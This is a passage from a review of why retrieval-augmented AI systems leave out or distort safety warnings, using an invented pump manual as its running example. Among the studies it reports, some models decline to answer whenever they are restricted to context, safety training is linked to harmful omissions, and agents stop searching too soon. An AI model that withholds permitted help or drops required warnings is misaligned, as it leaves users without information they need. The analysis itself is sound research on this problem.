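Walker and colleagues tested both designs and ordinary RAG on 100 maintenance questions. For each question they wrote a reference technical answer and marked the relevant excerpts from two UK safety regulations, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations and the Work at Height Regulations. They ran every system with keyword, embedding and hybrid search, tried 1,330 combinations of settings, and kept the one with the highest average of technical and safety recall.

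| Search | System | Passages retrieved | Technical recall | Safety recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Ordinary RAG | 10 | 92.5% | 9% |
| Embedding | RAGuard | 3 technical, 7 safety | 53.5% | 92% |
| Embedding | SafetyClamp | 5 technical, 5 safety | 79% | 95% |
| Hybrid | Ordinary RAG | 4 | 59.5% | 1% |
| Hybrid | RAGuard | 1 technical, 4 safety | 38% | 74% |
| Hybrid | SafetyClamp | 3 technical, 4 safety | 58.5% | 71% |
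| Keyword | Ordinary RAG | 2 | 25% | 0% |
| Keyword | RAGuard | 1 technical, 2 safety | 16.5% | 15% |
| Keyword | SafetyClamp | 2 technical, 2 safety | 25% | 15% |

With embedding search, RAGuard raised safety recall from 9% to 92% but lowered technical recall by 39 points, because only three of the ten places were left for technical passages. SafetyClamp lowered technical recall by 13.5 points. This smaller loss is odd because in all three of SafetyClamp's best settings the reserved slots add up to the total, leaving no spare places to fill. According to the published formulas, RAGuard with five safety slots and five technical slots would return the same ten passages. The improvement seems to come from the even split, or from some difference in how the two programs merge their results that the paper doesn't describe.

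For now, the 9% for ordinary RAG is weak evidence that similarity ranking places safety passages too low to be retrieved. Walker and colleagues say that this system retrieved from a single index, but not whether that index included the regulations. If it held only technical documents, the system could not have found the required clauses. A score above zero suggests that some of the regulatory text was there, unless the scoring also accepted similar passages from manuals. A fairer test would put all the documents in one index and compare ordinary top-k with reserved slots.

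A second puzzle is that a later figure in the paper gives much lower safety recall, with 4.25% for ordinary RAG with embedding search, 51.75% for RAGuard and 43.75% for SafetyClamp. The paper doesn't explain the change. It defines recall as finding at least one required clause. A yes-or-no score like this on 100 questions always comes out as a whole percentage, as every safety score in the tuning results does. The later scores include quarters of a percentage point, so they are probably the average share of required clauses found. Some settings may also have changed, since RAGuard's technical recall is 66.5% in the figure, up from 53.5%.

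Someone working on a turbine needs search to find every required clause. RAGuard with embedding search did this for 7% of questions and SafetyClamp for 6%, while the hybrid and keyword versions were at or near zero. These low rates are less surprising given that each additional required clause lowers the chance of finding them all. If a question had four required clauses and search found each independently with probability 0.5175, it would find at least one 95% of the time and all four 7% of the time, close to the reported 92% and 7%. The paper doesn't give the number of clauses per question, so four is only a guess that fits these figures.

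Reserved slots don't change how the system ranks passages within the safety index. Section 2.4 no longer competes with the filter parts list, but it still competes with every other warning. A warning about disposing of used filters may well resemble the question more. Someone also has to decide which passages belong in the safety index. This is easy for regulations, which are separate documents, but harder for a warning in the middle of a procedure.

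However, RAGuard's method added only about half a millisecond to each search. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a similar solution, developed independently for a government agency's technical support assistant. Embedding search had ranked a relevant support ticket first or second, but the system also boosted manuals for questions about procedures. This pushed eight manual chunks above the ticket, which the answer then didn't mention. The developers fixed this by guaranteeing places for the top general search results and putting them first in the context.

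Walker and colleagues measured only what the search retrieved and left the effect on generated answers to future work. Reserved slots seem worthwhile as a minimum measure, but a 7% rate of complete retrieval is far too low for a technician to rely on.

### Auditing what search missed

The wind study could count missing clauses because its designers had marked the required ones beforehand. Most operators have no such labels. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that top-k search rarely reports its recall, so an agent has no way to detect which passages the search missed.

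Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, propose looking for evidence of missing documents instead of trying to label every relevant one. Their audit works on top of an existing system:

1. The system retrieves passages and answers the question as usual.
2. A language model lists the topics covered by the answer and the passages. It also records names, numbers and dates from the question and answer.
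3. The model writes five new questions about relevant topics that are not on the list. Each must include one of the recorded names or numbers, which keeps it close to the original subject.
4. The same search component retrieves up to 50 passages for each new question.
5. An LLM judge decides whether each new passage adds a topic, repeats one or is irrelevant.
6. The process repeats until a round finds nothing new or reaches a limit, by default three rounds.

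For the pump, the model might generate the question "What should I do before opening the pump to change the filter?" This is much closer to the wording of section 2.4 than the original question was, so the same search component has a good chance of finding that section.

Joshi and colleagues tested the audit on collections of encyclopedia, news and biomedical text. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking two to four passages, the audit found 90% of the needed passages within an average of 238 candidates. Hybrid search with the original question found 77% in its first 500 results. In another test, they deleted needed passages from the initial results, and the audit recovered at least 98% of them.

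Keyword, embedding and hybrid search all missed some documents that the audit found, even with 500 results each. Three people read 123 of these documents without knowing how the LLM judge had classified them. By majority vote, they judged that 79% added a relevant fact that the original answer lacked.

The audit can miss warnings in two ways. When it missed a needed passage on the question sets with only a few per question, the usual reason was that none of the new questions led to it. In 95% of these cases the passage never reached the judge. If none of the new questions concern hazards, the audit can therefore miss the same warning as the original search. The topic list is also coarse by design. If the system has retrieved the lockout instruction, the audit may mark "precautions before opening" as covered even though the instruction to bleed V3 is missing. Joshi and colleagues recommend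 finer tracking where individual instances matter, as they surely do for safety instructions.

The audit takes 250 to 500 model calls per question, which cost between $0.59 and $2.05 in the benchmark tests, so it is meant for periodic samples. It makes sense to run it before switching to a new embedding model or index. Any warning it recovers is definite evidence of a gap, but it can also come back clean when something is missing.

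A test set with known answers gives a firmer measurement. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has 500 questions about a fictional technology company, and 20 of them can be answered fully only by using every relevant document. To write these 20, Sun and colleagues had a model generate groups of four to ten documents and spread the facts among them, so that reading only part of a group leaves the answer incomplete. They then checked which documents each question needed by pooling the results of three search systems and having three LLM judges assess them.

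On these 20 questions, embedding search found 33% of the needed documents in its first ten results, and keyword search found 47%. An agent that explored the files with command-line tools found 59%, but it answered 35% of the questions correctly, against 40% for each of the simpler methods. That difference is a single answer, so better recall brought no visible gain in correctness. Keyword search also beat embedding search here, the reverse of the result on wind turbines, so teams have good reason to test both on their own documents.

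Nobody seems to have built an equivalent benchmark for machinery manuals. It would need questions phrased as technicians ask them, with no hint that a hazard exists, and, for each question, a list of every passage that an adequate answer requires. The main score should be the share of questions for which search finds every listed passage.

### Larger k and whole manuals

One obvious remedy could be to retrieve more chunks. In the invented ranking, raising k from 5 to 10 would bring in section 2.4. Zhang offers some support for this remedy. One search method, trained on examples from the same collection of tools, ranked 58% of the tools it missed between 17th and 50th, below the cutoff of 16.

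How much a larger k helps depends on the size of the collection. Joshi and colleagues included a set of only 609 news articles, where the first 500 results contained 88–100% of the needed evidence. Similarly, a large enough k retrieves most of a single pump manual with a few hundred chunks. Across a manufacturer's whole library, the next 100 chunks may just be more filter procedures. Some biomedical documents didn't appear in the first 500 results of any of three kinds of search, so a larger k doesn't reliably solve the problem.

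A system that knows which machine the user has could skip search and give the model the entire manual. This would remove the need to rank passages within the manual, and there seems to be little reason to search a short one. The financial reports used in *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) averaged 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, or roughly 800 tokens per page. At that density, the 961-page Cessna 172 manual would take about 780,000 tokens, which fits in the largest contexts that current models accept. The medical coding manuals in *Tasks over Application Manuals* exceed 3,300 pages and probably would not fit.

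Ha and colleagues considered uploading the whole Cessna manual to the model but decided against it. They argue that the model's internal processing isn't transparent, while retrieved pages show where an answer came from. They also found typographical errors in test questions that a model had written from the manual. The transparency argument has some force in aviation, but a system could also require page references when the model has the whole manual. The typographical errors are weak evidence of whether the model would overlook a warning.

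A stronger objection to supplying the whole manual is that models can ignore relevant text in the middle of long inputs. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) cites this effect as a reason why a larger context is not enough by itself. The whole manual also costs more to process for each question, and it still lacks anything its writers left to another document. As a compromise, the system could include the safety chapter every time and search only the rest. This would give the model section 2.4 for any question about the pump, but none of these studies tested it.

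### Agents that search repeatedly

The most promising response is to let the model search again. In agentic RAG, as Mishra and colleagues define it, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. It can follow the "See 2.4" in the filter procedure to that section. Even without a reference, it can infer that a pressurised pump needs isolating and search for the instructions.

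Some of the best results come from Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft, who gave a model tools to search a collection, find text within a document and open long stretches of it. On 150 questions about company financial reports, the system answered 92% correctly, compared with 24% for a traditional RAG system. A model that received the right pages directly scored 94%, so the system had almost eliminated the errors caused by search. However, each question concerned a single document.

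The same system did much worse when the evidence was spread across several documents. In one part of another benchmark, questions needed about seven documents each. Scoring only the top-ranked document, which limits recall to roughly 14% on such questions, Suresh and colleagues found that their two agents reached 4.8% and 7.1%, while plain keyword search reached 5.4%. They attribute the weakness to a design that focuses on a few valuable sources, and suggest that future systems should recognise when a question needs broader coverage.

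Esfandiarpoor and colleagues at NVIDIA tested an agent instructed to find every relevant document. With the same embedding model, the agent improved a standard ranking score by an average of 8.7 points out of 100 across two benchmarks. The score rose 4.9 points on business documents, which are closer to manuals, and 12.5 on questions that require more reasoning. The average search took 107 seconds instead of 0.67 and used 764,000 input tokens, about as many as reading the whole Cessna manual once.

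Further searching can recover missed documents, but it can also lead a model to wrong evidence. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), the first round of search missed the needed document for 18 of 120 questions and later rounds found it. The agent generally did better than ordinary RAG on these questions. In one case, a chunk boundary had separated a date from the matching text, and the agent found the right chunk on its fourth attempt. On another question, extra searching led it to plausible but wrong evidence. Across all 120 questions, the agent had no consistent advantage over ordinary RAG.

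Zhang's results are the closest to the pump problem. In one of the systems tested, a model navigates a hierarchy of tools, much as a reader might use a table of contents. It found all the tools needed for 30% of 345 requests, while search methods that used at most one model call and no training on those tools did so for less than 10%. In 162 of the system's 241 failures, the main cause was that the model found the tool named in the request but not the tools that had to run first, which is the same mistake as finding the filter procedure and missing the lockout. The system needed a median of 31 model calls and about five minutes per request. A search method trained on 90 labelled requests did about as well, at 33%, with no model calls during search. For a manufacturer that can label its own examples, training may be the better choice.

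*Tasks over Application Manuals* tested agents on the actual text of long manuals. In the medical coding task, agents had to read a hospital summary and list every diagnosis code the rules require. Ordinary RAG with GPT-5 found 33% of the codes, and an agent that could search repeatedly found 37%. Both systems may have found fewer codes because their prompts included the instruction to "prefer conservative omission over guessing". The researchers also examined 50 failures of a third system, which browsed the manuals with special tools. In 7 of them, the agent stopped before completing the procedure. In most of the others, it took a wrong branch early and continued consistently from there.

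Search agents often stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which specially trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Agents can also discard relevant documents they have found. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find papers that inspired later research. The first 100 search results contained 70% of the relevant papers. Two agents found almost none of the other 30%, and kept only 57% and 48% of the relevant papers from those 100 in their top results.

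Most of these experiments used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may search more thoroughly. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 made 9.2 searches per question on business documents, while a weaker open model made 2.4 and scored lower. But a more capable model still needs a way to tell when it has found everything. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) describes this as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist".

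*Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a design that sets explicit conditions for sufficient evidence for each research step before the search begins. For a maintenance procedure, one condition could be that the agent has found the instructions to follow before opening the machine, or has established that there are none. It is difficult to establish that there are none by search alone. If a technical writer had entered "none" under "Required first" in the chunk's metadata record, the agent could stop searching. Without such an entry, it can only continue until it reaches its search limit.

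## How the model leaves out content it was given

Suppose search has worked, and the context contains the filter procedure, both torque values and all of section 2.4. The model generates instructions to isolate the pump, lock out the supply, wait 10 minutes, replace the filter element and tighten the bolts to 45 N·m, or 28 N·m for aluminium housings. It omits the step of bleeding valve V3, which was in the same chunk as the 10-minute wait. The answer includes five of the six required facts, but a user who follows it on a pump with an accumulator will open the pump while it is under pressure.

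Better search can't fix an answer that omits content the model was given. The same question and passages can produce a more or less complete answer depending on the model, the instructions and the order of the passages. Some accounts of RAG don't account for this failure. *LARAG* (Bolognesi, Estatico and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a standard system as one whose completeness depends solely on how well the selected passages match the question.

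There are four main candidate causes. To test for each one, a developer would keep section 2.4 in the context and change one other thing:

| Candidate cause | Change that should bring back the V3 instruction |
|---|---|
| The model answers only the literal question | Ask what to do before opening the pump |
| Instructions or training favour short answers | Remove the request for brevity, or ask for every precaution |
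| The model reads some positions in the context poorly | Move section 2.4 to the start or the end |
| Other passages distract the model | Remove the parts list and the other filter chunks |

Nobody seems to have run all four tests on warnings from manuals. The available studies each cover part of the problem, and most use other kinds of text.

### How much goes missing

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tracked individual facts from the search results to the answer. They used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of required facts, called must-have statements, with 1,924 in total, or nearly ten per question. Clinicians had marked the statements for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o selected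 them from expert explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with its choices 81% of the time.

GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question twice, once without documents and once with the 16 highest-ranked passages from medical articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Medical experts recorded whether each passage supported each statement, which passages the answer cited, and whether the answer included the statement. A partly covered statement counted as half. The table shows completeness as a percentage.

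| Supporting passage | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

Even when GPT-4o had a supporting passage and cited it, its answers covered about two thirds of the must-have content. Retrieval raised coverage by just three points. When the passage was in the context but the answer did not cite it, GPT-4o covered less than it did with no documents.

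These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much missing content the model had in front of it. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the must-have statements, passages it retrieved but did not cite covered another 10.1%, and the remaining 59.3% had no support in the context. Multiplying each share by the proportion missing from the answers gives:

(30.6 × 0.332 + 10.1 × 0.412) / (30.6 × 0.332 + 10.1 × 0.412 + 59.3 × 0.436) ≈ 0.36

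So a little over a third of the missing content had at least partial support in the context. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 34%. The calculation is approximate because the shares are averages over questions, while the completeness figures pool all the statements. Poor search was the larger problem in this system, but fixing it would have left many omissions.

The difference between cited and uncited passages is harder to interpret. An answer that omits a fact doesn't need to cite the passage containing it, so the missing citation may be a result of the omission rather than its cause. The comparison with unaided answers doesn't apply to manuals, because without retrieved text GPT-4o can provide far more information about medicine than about any particular pump.

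The closest evidence from technical documentation comes from Palnikov and Gavrilova, who sorted 100 imperfect answers about Kubernetes by type of error. They randomly sampled 50 from each of two fine-tuned Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

| Type of error | 3B model | 8B model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on an exact value, such as a command or version | 20 | 33 | 53 |
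| Incomplete answer | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Search missed the passage | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Unsupported content | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An answer was eligible if its word overlap with the reference, measured as F1, was below a perfect 1. This test is strict enough that a correct answer can be eligible just because it has extra words. If the reference is "30 seconds" and the model writes "The default is 30 seconds", two of the model's five words match, so precision is 0.4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57. None of the four types covers a correct answer in different words, so the count may include some harmless differences.

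The sample consists only of imperfect answers, so it shows the mix of errors but not how often errors occur. Incomplete answers outnumbered unsupported ones six to one, a useful corrective to the usual focus on hallucination. These proportions are unlikely to hold for a current frontier model. Both Llama models date from 2024 and are very small by today's standards. Palnikov and Gavrilova had trained them on short reference answers and gave each only two chunks. Even between these two models, the number of incomplete answers fell from 17 to 7.

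Small models can also fail to use a retrieved passage at all, rather than just leaving out a detail. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examines 2,588 failures by models with up to 7 billion parameters, all on questions where the model had received a passage containing the answer. Depending on the model, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage in 61% to 100% of failures. The 7-billion-parameter model hedged or refused to answer in 24% of its failures.

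*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a medical benchmark built from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions. Failing to recommend an appropriate action counts as an omission, and recommending an inappropriate one counts as an error of commission. In a revised version with tests from mid-2026, the systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, quotes an earlier version as finding potential for serious harm in 23% of cases, with omissions making up 76% of the errors.

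Most of these systems did not use retrieval. The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines, and the four tools had the lowest error rates. The 80% figure therefore does not measure how often models drop content from their context, because Wu and colleagues counted every action the doctors considered appropriate, whether or not a system had retrieved a passage recommending it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the patient's own doctor.

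They were also strict about actions that the answer only implied, and often graded them as missing. This seems harsh for advice between doctors but right for a pump manual, because a reader can't infer "bleed valve V3 to 0 bar" from a general reminder to make the pump safe.

Omission has been studied much less than hallucination. Reiter searched the papers from two large 2025 conferences on language technology. At one, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At the other, 64 mentioned "hallucination" and one mentioned "omission".

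### Answering only the literal question

One explanation is that the model reads section 2.4 but treats it as background, because the user asked how to change a filter and a literal answer starts with the bolts.

Models often give correct steps without mentioning the danger of following them. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security, includes a question about removing spyware. Most models explained the technical steps without mentioning that, in cases of domestic abuse, sudden removal can trigger physical violence. This closely resembles the pump case, but nothing shows that these models had a passage about the danger in their context. They may not have known about the danger, or may have failed to recall it.

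*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) comes closer to testing the explanation, because it changes how the request is worded. It gives models an image and an ordinary request with a dangerous consequence that the user doesn't mention. Gemini-3-Pro failed to recognise the hazard at all in 29.7% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 34.5%. When the researchers rewrote the requests to express malicious intent, GPT-5.1's failures fell to 1.5%.

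GPT-5.1 could evidently recognise most of these hazards, but often did so only when the wording pointed to them. The rewriting isn't a clean test, though, because it also turns an innocent request into a harmful one, which developers train models to notice. Explicit safety rules would be more practical for a manual's publisher, and they reduced complete failures by 64.8% for one open model and 33.4% for another. For the pump, the equivalent rule would require the model to include every precaution in the passages that applies to the task, even if the user didn't ask about safety.

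Asking a model directly about hazards does not ensure that it lists them all. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) described 404 laboratory situations to models and asked them to list the risks. No model covered more than 70% of the hazards on the reference lists. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the models tested are older, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

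In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers. The reference list had three risks: ignition of the vapour, burns from hot containers or spills, and harm from breathing the vapour. GPT-4o listed flammable vapours, open containers and a faulty temperature control, but explained each only as a fire risk, so it covered one of the three reference risks. Zhou and colleagues found that models tend to overemphasise hazards they treat as high-risk and neglect others. An answer about the pump could likewise contain several reminders about electricity and none about pressure.

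So answering the question literally probably explains some omissions, and the wording of the request clearly matters. But the strongest tests involve hazards that the model had to recognise for itself, so they don't measure how often a model omits a written warning in a retrieved chunk because the user asked about something else.

### Requests for brevity

The evidence that brevity causes omissions is stronger, because researchers can change the length of an answer without changing anything else. Zhou and colleagues did this after noticing that GPT-4o-mini identified more hazards than the larger GPT-4o. The smaller model wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the reference hazards. When every model had to list exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o did better. Most models covered more of the reference hazards when they listed more, and the gain was bigger from 3 to 5 than from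 5 to 10. Limiting length therefore directly caused omissions, at least when the limit was tight.

Models also leave out content when given a general request to be brief. According to *Beyond Truncation* (2026), the instruction "Be concise" shortened the answers of three open models by 36–50%. The models wrote different answers with less content, rather than cutting repetition from the original ones.

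*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compares ordinary and brief answers from ten small open models by measuring the share of a reference text's words that reappear in the answer in the same order. Asking for a brief answer lowered this share by 2 to 11 points for six models and raised it slightly for the other four. Word overlap can't show whether the lost words were padding or warnings.

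Developers may also encourage short answers without meaning to. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a small experiment that kept the retrieved passages fixed for 50 questions and changed only the instruction about length. One-sentence answers scored higher on faithfulness than detailed ones, but detailed answers scored higher after an adjustment for length. Shorter answers make fewer claims, so a grader has fewer to reject.

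For the pump, an answer that consists only of "isolate the pump" has a faithfulness of 100% and a completeness of one sixth. A team that selects its prompt by faithfulness alone could easily choose one that leads the model to omit warnings.

It is less clear that training makes models too brief. General training seems to encourage longer answers. *Beyond Truncation* cites earlier findings that reward models, which score answers during training, strongly favour longer ones, as do LLM judges. Training on a narrow task could make answers shorter. The two Kubernetes models learned from short reference answers, which may have taught them to stop early, but Palnikov and Gavrilova did not report how many answers were incomplete before that training.

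Safety training may also cause omission by teaching models to avoid saying anything harmful, even if they then say too little. *IatroBench* (2026) scores six models on clinical questions for harm through omission and commission. Every model caused some harm by omission, with average scores from 0.79 for Claude Opus to 2.28 for Llama 4 Maverick. Four of the six scored below 0.5 for commission.

The study ranked Opus and GPT-5.2 in advance as the two models with the most safety training. Both had much higher scores for omission than for commission, as the theory predicts. But Opus also had the lowest omission score of all six models, which is hard to reconcile with safety training as the main cause. Opus also graded the answers, so its own score may be less reliable. The effect of safety training on dropped warnings is still a conjecture.

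Instructions about sources can also cause omissions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tests a model told to answer only from the context. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no context and a different instruction. Telling a model to answer only from the context is a sensible defence against fabrication, but if search misses section 2.4, the model may also leave out the general advice to isolate a machine before opening it.

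Prompting models for complete answers has had mixed results. Wu and colleagues tried prompts with an example answer that encouraged full recommendations. General-purpose models improved, but the four clinical retrieval tools got worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that the tools' built-in instructions were already well tuned and that the extra prompt interfered with them. A team adding "include all warnings" to a working system should therefore measure the effect before relying on it.

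### Position in a long context

Many models use information from some parts of their context better than from others. In the best-known pattern, "lost in the middle", models answering questions from several retrieved documents are most accurate when the document with the answer comes first or last, and least accurate when it is in between. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes this pattern and presents a training method that makes accuracy depend less on the document's position. The method was tested on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and on sets of 10 to 30 documents.

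The pattern isn't universal. *Lost at the End* (2026) studies systems that answer questions about images and finds that models favour the earliest passages. It also cites evidence that the direction of the bias varies between model families.

The effect of position varies just as widely. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares school maths problems at the end of a long input with the same problems in the middle. With inputs of about 64,000 tokens, a Qwen model solved 94% of the problems at the end and none of those in the middle. The MiMo model dropped from 96% to 8%, while a DeepSeek model solved 98% in both places. On science questions in 8,000-token inputs, all nine models did worse when the question was in the middle, but only one of the drops was statistically significant.

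Position has therefore been shown to cause some models to fail, while it makes no visible difference to others. These experiments test whether a model can answer a question or solve a problem, not whether it includes a warning. It seems reasonable to expect that a model that can't solve a problem in the middle of its context will also overlook a valve instruction there, but that is an inference.

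A typical RAG context of ten 400-word chunks is only a few thousand tokens long, much shorter than the contexts with the worst failures. A passage's position matters more when the system gives the model a whole pump manual, where hundreds of pages could follow the safety chapter.

The order of the chunks is easy to change. In the earlier invented ranking, section 2.4 came ninth, so a system that passes on ten chunks in ranked order would place it second to last. RAGuard puts its safety passages last, just before the user's question. This should suit a model that uses the end of its context well, but could be the wrong choice for one that uses the beginning better.

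A system could also repeat a warning. When the maths problem appeared both in the middle and at the end, the Qwen model's score rose from 0% to 84%, and MiMo's returned to 96%. Repeating four safety instructions would add very few tokens to a long context, so this looks like an easy precaution.

### Distraction by other passages

The remaining possible cause is the rest of the context. A model given the right page may do worse because it was also given three others.

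*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test. The benchmark has 15,000 questions that people wrote about real PDFs, including reports, research papers and manuals. Annotators marked the pages needed for nearly every answer. The researchers put 1,452 of the questions to nine models, first with images of only the needed pages and then with the three pages that a search ranked highest.

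They then looked separately at the questions for which those three pages included every needed page. Search had missed nothing for these questions, so the main difference was the extra pages. Two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the needed pages alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9.

In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The prompt and image resolution were the same in both conditions, and the gap disappeared on one-page documents, where there were no extra pages to add. These checks are good evidence that extra pages interfered with reading. The Gemini models are from 2025, and extra pages affected the newer models in the test much less. A missing page hurt those newer models far more, lowering their scores by 35 to 39 points.

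VELD-QA tests whether a model can find and interpret what the user asked for, so its 2–4% figure for frontier models does not show how often they omit warnings. The grading requires every requested part of an answer but gives no credit for an unrequested warning. A model could give the correct bolt torque and receive full marks without mentioning the accumulator.

The benchmark also shows that models misread pages even without distracting material. Given only the needed pages, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 81.7%. Tables were especially difficult. When Sourati and colleagues added human transcriptions of the tables to the same pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points. A model could therefore omit content from a torque table even if that page were the only one in the context. Manuals and tutorials were the hardest type of document. The nine models averaged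 48.4% on them when given the top three pages, though this is based on only 68 questions.

When given every page instead of the top three, five of the nine models scored lower, while the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.8 to 4.3 points higher. Those three gained 5 to 8 points on documents of up to 100 pages and 1.6 to 3.5 points on longer ones. The system read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined the findings, so the test doesn't show how the models perform with a whole manual in one context. A warning could also get lost when the system combines its findings.

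The laboratory-safety results are more alarming but harder to explain. When Zhou and colleagues added a standard retrieval system to the models they tested, most of the models did worse, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Performance fell on both the multiple-choice questions and the laboratory scenarios. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that the retrieved material came from authoritative sources such as the US workplace safety agency OSHA and the World Health Organization.

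Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that general safety passages, though accurate, distracted the models from small but important details in the scenario. Comparing models with and without retrieval can't separate distraction from poor search, which they blame for a chemistry agent's losses on their multiple-choice questions. To test the hypothesis, they would need to compare the right passages alone with the same passages plus others, as Sourati and colleagues did.

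The commentary recommends that the model draft an answer before retrieving, then reconcile the draft with the retrieved constraints. This might help in a laboratory, where the model's training already covers most of the general hazards. For the pump, the draft would contain nothing about V3, so the model would have to add that information during reconciliation.

Another response is to remove irrelevant passages before they reach the model. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on their experts' judgements and combined it with better search queries. On 45 published clinical cases, Llama-3.1-8B's answers covered 45.4% of the must-have content with both changes and 44.2% with ordinary retrieval. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to 5.6 points, so it is unclear whether the changes make answers more complete.

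Filtering also poses a particular risk for manuals, because a filter trained on examples where relevant passages resemble the question could remove both the parts list and the lockout instructions.

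## How answers alter or invent content

An answer can mention every step in the manual and still be dangerous if it changes when a step applies. Suppose the model receives section 2.4 and writes, "On units with an accumulator, wait 10 minutes and bleed valve V3 to 0 bar." The manual requires the wait for all pumps and the bleeding only for pumps with an accumulator. The model has attached the condition to both steps, so someone whose pump has no accumulator will skip the wait.

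Nobody seems to have measured how often RAG systems distort or fabricate the safety instructions in machinery manuals. The available evidence comes from legal research tools, summaries of scientific papers, health searches and general-knowledge questions.

### Values, strength and conditions

The simplest distortion is a changed value or identifier, such as "V8" for "V3". A technician would probably question an instruction to wait 10 hours, but V8 looks as plausible as V3 to anyone who hasn't seen the manual. Problems with exact values are common, and accounted for more than half of the imperfect Kubernetes answers that Palnikov and Gavrilova classified.

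Similar names can lead to the same kind of mistake. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial tools that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. One of them, Lexis+ AI, explained the "equity clean-up doctrine" by describing the "clean hands" doctrine, which is a different rule.

An answer can also change the strength of a requirement. In technical writing, "must" usually marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an answer that changes "you must lock out the supply" to "you should lock out the supply" presents a required step as optional. Ask Practical Law AI, another of the legal tools, similarly weakened a rule of evidence. The rule limits the use of a dying person's statement in American federal courts to homicide prosecutions and civil cases. According to the tool, lawyers "commonly" invoke the rule in homicide prosecutions,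 but it could in theory apply to any case.

Turning a recommendation into a requirement usually does less harm. If the manual recommends a torque wrench and the answer presents it as required, the user loses a little time. But if every recommendation reads like a requirement, the real requirements no longer stand out.

Systems can add conditions to a rule as well as omit them. Magesh and colleagues found that Ask Practical Law AI had added one to a rule about suing the US government over wrongs by federal officers. The tool limited the rule to officers who were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests, but the article it cited explained that there was no such limit. The misplaced accumulator condition is the same error. In another answer, the tool repeated an article's statement of a general ban on gun possession but omitted the next part, which reported that the relevant appeals court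 had struck the ban down.

An answer can also combine steps for two products into one procedure. In the earlier invented ranking, the fourth chunk was the filter procedure for another pump model. If that model needs a wait of only 3 minutes, the answer might give that waiting time with the valve number and torques for the user's pump. Each detail appears in the retrieved text, so a checker that looks up each claim separately, without checking which pump it concerns, would find no error.

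A third legal tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, made a comparable mistake when it credited a court with recognising players' full rights to their creations in an online game. The cited passage described an announcement recognising those rights by the defendant, the company that ran the game. An answer drawn from technical documentation can make the same kind of mistake by giving one pump's waiting time for another.

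Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may get an exception wrong because it has seen far more text about the general rule and follows its training instead of the context it was given. For example, if most of the pumps in the training data needed a five-minute wait, a model might answer five minutes when the documentation specifies ten. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

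### A true sentence without its condition

The torque for aluminium housings shows why conditions need special care. The manual's rule is conditional: if the housing is aluminium, tighten the bolts to 28 N·m. The rule is correct for every pump in the range, because it makes no claim about other housings. Without the condition, "tighten the bolts to 28 N·m" claims more than the manual does, and it is wrong for every pump with a different housing. With A for "the housing is aluminium" and T for "the correct torque is 28 N·m":

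T implies (A → T), but (A → T) does not imply T

Leaving out a whole step makes an answer incomplete, but the remaining steps are still correct. For example, "Isolate the pump and lock out the supply" gives only two of the manual's four instructions, and both are accurate. Leaving out a condition can make the answer contradict the manual, so the omission is also a distortion, even though the model only removed words.

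The manual's instruction is "tighten the bolts to 45 N·m, or 28 N·m for aluminium housings". It can go wrong in several ways:

| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Tighten to 45 N·m | About 61% too tight on aluminium housings |
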